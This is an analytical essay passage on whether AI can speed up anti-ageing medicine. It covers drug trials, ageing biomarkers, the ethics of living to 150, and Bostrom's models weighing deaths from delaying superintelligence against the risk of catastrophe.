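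In June 2025 Insilico Medicine wrote that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed clinical testing. Rentosertib can't finish its phase 3 trial before the summer of 2027. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in phase 3 trials in late 2025, but people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Demis Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, had hoped to begin its first human trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026. Isomorphic's own programmes are for cancer and immune diseases.

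*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the best-known count of success rates, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mostly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, which is close to the usual rate, and only ten molecules had got that far. These results are what one would expect if AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates well but is no better than people at choosing which biological target to aim at, though the sample is too small to be sure.

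None of these drugs was developed to slow ageing. Retro Biosciences, a company with that aim, started with $180 million from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It wants to add ten healthy years to human life, a much smaller goal than doubling lifespan. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro reported that they had used a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, to redesign two of the four proteins used in Yamanaka's reprogramming method. The new versions raised the activity of certain stem-cell markers more than fiftyfold in laboratory dishes.

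This result bears on ageing more directly than any of the drugs above, and it shows that AI can improve proteins that biologists have studied for nearly twenty years. But turning cells into stem cells more efficiently is mainly useful for growing replacement cells outside the body. Inside the body, the danger is that cells will revert too far towards stem cells. Like most companies working on ageing, Retro has to start with a disease. Its first drug for people, RTR242, is meant to help cells clear away waste, and the company planned to begin testing it in Australia in late 2025 as a treatment for Alzheimer's.

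### Why ageing is harder to test than a disease

A lung trial can measure breathing after a year, but a trial of an anti-ageing drug would ideally measure how long people live. The length of that trial would depend on the drug's effect.

Suppose 3,000 people aged 70 join a trial on the same day and half of them get a drug. Without it, their risk of death is 2.7% a year and grows by 10% with each year of age, as on the Gompertz curve. If the drug immediately halved the risk, to that of a 63-year-old, about 65 deaths would normally be enough to show the effect, and the trial would take about a year. If the drug instead halved the rate of ageing, the treated group's risk would be only 5% lower than the untreated group's after one year and 22% lower after five. The trial would then take about eight years, or five with 12,000 people.

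So Amodei's reply about strong drugs works well for treatments that reverse ageing but badly for treatments that slow it, even by half. A trial of either kind of treatment would also show only that fewer people die in their seventies, not whether the people treated would live to 150.

Researchers could avoid much of this wait if they had a reliable biomarker, which Amodei puts first among their needs. Austad and colleagues agree that the lack of a direct measure of the rate of ageing holds back drug development. They propose 12 "aging rate indicators", bodily changes that slow-ageing mice seem to share, whether a drug, a diet or a mutation slowed their ageing. Researchers still have to find out whether the same changes occur in people.

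Most existing biomarkers are "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in their blood or cells. Insilico applied six of them to blood from 42 patients in the rentosertib trial. The Next Web reported that at week four, clocks trained to predict age estimated that the patients taking 30 mg twice a day were 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected. The chemist Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, was impressed that six clocks built by different groups agreed.

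Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk in one clock. But the drug may simply have treated the patients' lungs. Lung disease alters many of the same blood proteins, and the researchers say they can't yet separate this explanation from an effect on ageing. The published reviews of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* also point out that part of the effect had faded by week 12 on many of the clocks, and that the dose that helped the lungs most had no detectable effect on the clocks trained to predict death. One referee saw little evidence that such clocks measure causes of ageing rather than its side effects. The researchers replied that changes in the clocks were only weakly related to changes in breathing, so better lungs could not fully explain the clock results. That is reasonable, but noisy clocks would also produce a weak relationship.

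Biomarkers have misled medicine before. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, and doctors had good reason to expect this to protect the heart. But in a trial of 15,000 people, more of those taking the drug died than of those not taking it, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2006. The mouse research that Austad and colleagues review gives a similar reason for caution. The diabetes drug canagliflozin, started in late middle age, lengthened the lives of males but shortened those of females, and researchers could discover this only by waiting for the mice to die.

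No medicines regulator licenses a drug because it lowers a score on a protein clock, according to The Next Web. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for particular diseases and conditions, and has never approved one for ageing itself.

Nir Barzilai, a geneticist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, designed the Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial to get around this. It would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo to 3,000 non-diabetic people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for about six years. The main outcome would be the time until a person dies or develops any of several diseases of old age, including heart disease, cancer and dementia. Barzilai's group discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015, and the agency was open to it. Ten years later the trial had still not begun, mainly because metformin is off patent and no company stands to profit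 from paying for the trial.

TAME would matter more as a precedent than as a test of a promising drug. In mice, adding metformin to rapamycin did not extend life significantly more than rapamycin alone had in earlier experiments. But if the FDA accepted the result of a trial like TAME, companies would have a model for testing stronger drugs. AI could help find those drugs, though it would do little to shorten a six-year trial.

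Efforts to get a life-extending drug approved have got further for dogs than for humans. The company Loyal is testing a daily pill, LOY-002, in about 1,300 older dogs. In February 2025 the FDA's veterinary centre accepted that the pill could reasonably be expected to extend their lives. This is one of the requirements for conditional approval, which lets a company sell an animal drug for up to five years while it collects the rest of the evidence. The FDA is evidently willing to consider a longer life as a benefit in its own right. But a ten-year-old dog has only a few years left, so the full evidence will arrive sooner than it would in a human trial, and this type of approval doesn't exist for human drugs.

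Recent changes to the rules for human drugs have mostly shortened other parts of the process. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would phase out some animal testing and offered selected companies a review in one or two months instead of about a year. In February 2026 its leaders said they would normally ask for one main trial instead of two. Montana went much further in 2025 with a law that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only phase 1. That would get experimental treatments to people sooner, but without a comparison group it would be hard to learn whether they worked.

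### The dispute of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public with a video in which Amodei predicted that mental illness, heart disease, Alzheimer's and cancer would be "relics of the past" in under ten years (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, answered that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible.

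Two days later, the AI critic Gary Marcus collected other replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). Ricks wrote that the forecast would be amazing but was "not likely", because the map of biology is still largely blank and randomized human trials are the slowest step, "the long pole in the tent". He expects progress to be "steady and incremental". The cardiologist Eric Topol called the goal impossible, though he described himself as very optimistic about AI in health. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it more realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic disease, like HIV.

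Both sides have a commercial interest, since Amodei was trying to attract investors and Ricks runs a company that AI might disrupt. But Ricks's second reason is consistent with the arithmetic above. For a drug to end a disease by 2036 on today's timetable, it would have to be in trials already or enter them very soon.

The video also went further than Amodei's 2024 essay. His timeline in the essay began only when powerful AI arrives, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out, and he set different goals for the four diseases. He expected Alzheimer's to become preventable but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse, and he allowed that some rare cancers might persist.

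The forecast is about diseases, not lifespan, although people often confuse the two. Heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's cause a little under half of all deaths in the United States. If all three disappeared and nothing else changed, Gompertz's curve implies that life expectancy would rise by about six years.

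## Whether much longer lives are worth wanting, and worth hurrying AI for

A life of 150 years might be good for the person living it but bad for everyone else. Even if it were good for everyone, that alone would not justify building advanced AI faster, because rushing has its own risks.

### Boredom, limits and decline

Philosophers usually discuss long life in its extreme form, immortality. The best-known argument against it is "The Makropulos Case" (1973), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He took the title from a Karel Čapek play about a woman who drank an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything now bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that anyone would end up like her, for these reasons:

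1. People have reason to go on living because they have what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child. These desires do not depend on assuming that one will be alive anyway, as the wish for a comfortable old age does.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the one living it remains the same person, and only if it serves aims that the person has now.
3. Someone whose character stays the same will eventually have done everything that could matter to a person of that character, and will be bored.
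4. Someone whose character changes enough to escape boredom will end up with aims that mean nothing to the person choosing now.
5. So nobody has good reason to want an endless life.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agrees that people don't want to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that they can. But others, such as music, good food, sex and prayer, become attractive again after a while, and a life with enough variety of these need not become boring. He also points out that people's characters change a great deal in an ordinary life, and few 20-year-olds see that as a reason not to reach 70.

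Fischer's argument seems stronger than Williams's, at least for the lifespans Dario Amodei predicts. Williams gives no reason to think people would run out of things to do by 150. His argument is stronger against lives of a thousand years, but someone bored at 900 could stop treatment, as Čapek's heroine does.

The bioethicist Leon Kass argues that "mortality makes life matter", and that people love a flower more because they know it will wither. This objection would apply to shorter extensions too. The 2025 Hastings Center Report essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* replies that most of us would be delighted if a tulip lasted an extra month. A life of 150 years would still end, so Kass needs a reason to think that today's limit is better than a later one, and it can't just be that today's limit is natural. In *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, Faragher (2015) imagines a land called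 Nofruit where everyone has scurvy. Its people regard scurvy as natural, so some worry about "medicalizing" it, although orange juice would cure it.

*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* makes a more modest case for limits. It responds to the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden, who holds that death deprives people of everything they would have enjoyed, and that medicine should let them live as long as they like. The essay gives the example of a professor who spends thousands of hours earning her credentials and then gives her time and energy to her students, a gift that means more because she knows she has only so many years. This is a good reason to respect people who refuse life-extending treatment but a weak one for denying it to anyone else, and the essay accepts that others may choose differently.

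In "Why I Hope to Die at 75" (2014), the oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that after that age, physical and mental decline makes the remaining years a burden on people and their families. The Hastings essay replies that ageing research aims to postpone this decline. That answers Emanuel if healthspan grows along with lifespan. If treatments only kept frail people alive longer, his objection would become stronger.

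Many old people also disagree with him about their own lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health for the rest of it. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

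### What people tell pollsters

In March and April 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would personally want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Most (56%) said no and 38% said yes, though 68% thought most other people would want the treatments. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Pew did not tell respondents they would be healthy at 110, so many of those who said no may have been imagining decades in a nursing home.

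In a survey published in 2021, the psychologists Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 people in three age groups whether they would take a hypothetical treatment that would let them live forever at an age of their choice. In every group, including one with an average age of 88, more people said they would refuse it than take it.

People answer differently when the question guarantees good health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner et al., 2016) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in which more than 70% wanted to live to 120 or longer if they would stay mentally and physically healthy. Joe Betts-LaCroix, a co-author, later co-founded Retro Biosciences. The comparison with Pew's 38% is rough because the two surveys offered different choices, but the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if people fear frailty more than they want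 to die at the usual age. All three surveys predate the recent promises about AI, so opinion may have changed since.

### Access, power and population

Two-thirds of Pew's respondents expected that only wealthy people would have access to life-extending treatments. The Hastings essay argues that governments should address this by widening access rather than stopping the research, and that prevention is usually cheaper than treating late-stage disease. Its examples of cheap prevention, good sleep and a network of friends, are irrelevant here because neither will enable anyone to live to 150.

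Cost will probably depend on the type of treatment. Faragher notes that a generic version of dasatinib, a drug that kills worn-out cells, might cost as little as $4 for a daily dose. Gene therapies cost far more. The CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease has a US list price of $2.2 million, and the reprogramming treatment now in human trials also depends on delivering genes to cells. If gene and cell therapies are the only treatments that work, the fear of unequal access will be justified for a long time.

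Longer lives could also keep the same people in power. More than half of US senators are already over 65, and Japanese has a word, *rougai*, for the harm done by old people who won't give up power. The Hastings essay replies that society changes faster today than in earlier centuries, even though people live longer, and that term limits can force turnover where necessary.

The historical part of this reply is weak. Lifespans rose in the past largely because fewer children died, which doesn't help leaders stay in office into their eighties. Term limits are a better answer, but they work only where leaders obey them. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Both were in their seventies and had been in power for more than a decade.

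The Hastings essay argues that longer lives would probably reduce the burden on the planet, because birth rates fall as countries become healthier, and Japan, Italy and South Korea, where people live longest, have shrinking populations. This goes too far, since parents have fewer children when they expect them all to survive, but it doesn't follow that people who stay fertile for longer would have fewer still. A stable population equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy, so doubling life expectancy would eventually double the population unless births fell.

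But births affect population size more than deaths do. If nobody ever died and every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the total could never reach twice the size of the first generation. South Korean women already have fewer than one child each on average. A country with that birth rate could absorb a doubled lifespan, but one where couples have three children could not do so for long.

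### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom argues that people alive today have a strong interest in getting advanced AI soon. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure ageing, it would prevent most of those deaths, so each day of delay means more people die. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI companies often do.

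Bostrom's simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The larger figure assumes that medicine ends ageing, so that everyone keeps a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death, about 0.07%. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. In November 2026 Bostrom's estimate made headlines as "1,200 to 1,400 years", though IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) noted that it was hypothetical and lacked clinical evidence.

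The 97% figure depends on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it, while the practical choice is usually whether to wait.

Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying in the next year, and launching AI now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of giving everyone a very long life. If the launch is delayed a year, each person's chance of a very long life is 0.99 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk that AI kills everyone when it is launched. This is better than 80% if *p* is below about 19.2%. So waiting a year improves each person's chance of a very long life if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

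The answer varies greatly with age. An 80-year-old with a 7% yearly risk of death should want the delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about six percentage points. For a 40-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.14%, a cut of about a tenth of a point is enough. Bostrom also concludes that the old and the sick have an interest in haste that the young and healthy do not share.

He also calculates how long to wait when safety research reduces the risk steadily. The best delay in years is

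*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe now, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, because a constant risk of that size leaves people 40 years on average.

That choice matters a great deal, because the model overstates early deaths. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die near the end of those 40 years. The table shows the best delay if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

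| Risk of catastrophe now | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 17 years |

With a more realistic death rate, the optimal wait under the same formula can be most of a decade instead of most of a year. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best pause is usually shorter, lasting months or a few years. He assumes that safety research will go fastest just after advanced AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly until the technology is ready, then being prepared to pause before releasing it widely. He adds that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

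### Three doubtful assumptions

All of this assumes that AI would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years, someone who died during a year's delay would lose 20 years, while the average person would lose about 60 in a catastrophe. In the example above, the cut in risk needed to justify the delay falls from 0.8 points to about 0.3. Under the same assumption, Bostrom's 97% falls to 33%. Even the mutation model, which assumes near-total success against ageing, gives lifespans far short of 1,400 years.

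The arithmetic also leaves out everyone not yet born. If, without extinction, the future would hold a hundred times as many people as are alive now, and each counts equally, the break-even falls from 0.8 points to less than 0.01, so almost any real gain in safety would justify a year's wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that deciding which timeline is best overall would require weighing other important factors.

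Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found a similar conflict. Humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, but selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger ones. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His criticism applies more to the first half of Bostrom's slogan than to the second.

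Finally, the argument assumes that ageing research needs the most advanced AI. If existing AI and ordinary experiments would produce the same treatments just as soon, delaying superintelligence would cause no extra deaths from ageing. A delay would probably slow treatments somewhat, since better AI should at least speed up the laboratory work. But clinical trials would still take years, so a year's delay in AI need not delay treatments by a year.

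### Funding longevity research to reduce the rush

In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) says that people tolerate reckless AI development partly because they see no other hope of escaping death from ageing, and that visible progress against ageing would weaken that motive. He argues that researchers mainly lack data on the effects of combining several treatments that repair the body's damage, and that a cleverer AI could not supply those data.

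Wood wants donors to pay for large mouse experiments. Treatment would start at 18 months, when the mice have about 12 months left, and aim to double that remaining time. This would lengthen their total lifespan by 40%, a lower target than the one Aubrey de Grey set in 2004. A first project, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Wood reports that their effects added up but fell short of the target. The next project will combine eight, though he expects that a third project, finishing by the end of 2030, may be necessary.

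Wood is executive director of the foundation that would receive the money, so he has a stake in the argument. But Bostrom's model supports part of it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less total mortality than ten years at today's rate (five years at the full rate, then 45 at a tenth of it).

The argument's weak point is its claim that fear of ageing drives AI developers. Wood offers no survey or other evidence for this, and he accepts that profit, geopolitics and prestige drive them too. The mouse results will also come too late to slow anyone down if superintelligence arrives before 2030. Funding the research still looks worthwhile for its own sake, but it is unlikely to make AI safer.

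### Promising cures and asking for a slower pace

Amodei is very optimistic about medicine but also calls for slower AI development. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that the risks of AI are the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. He thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while people could still do a great deal about the risks. He avoided dwelling on the benefits because AI companies that do so "can come off like propagandists", though two years later his company was promising investors an end to cancer.

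In the same month as that promise, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These positions are compatible, since someone who expects AI to cure most diseases has more reason to make sure that people survive its arrival. On the assumptions of the worked example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.13 to 0.2 percentage points. Several such waits would add up, but if the starting risk is near 20%, two or three months of serious testing could plausibly reduce it by that much.
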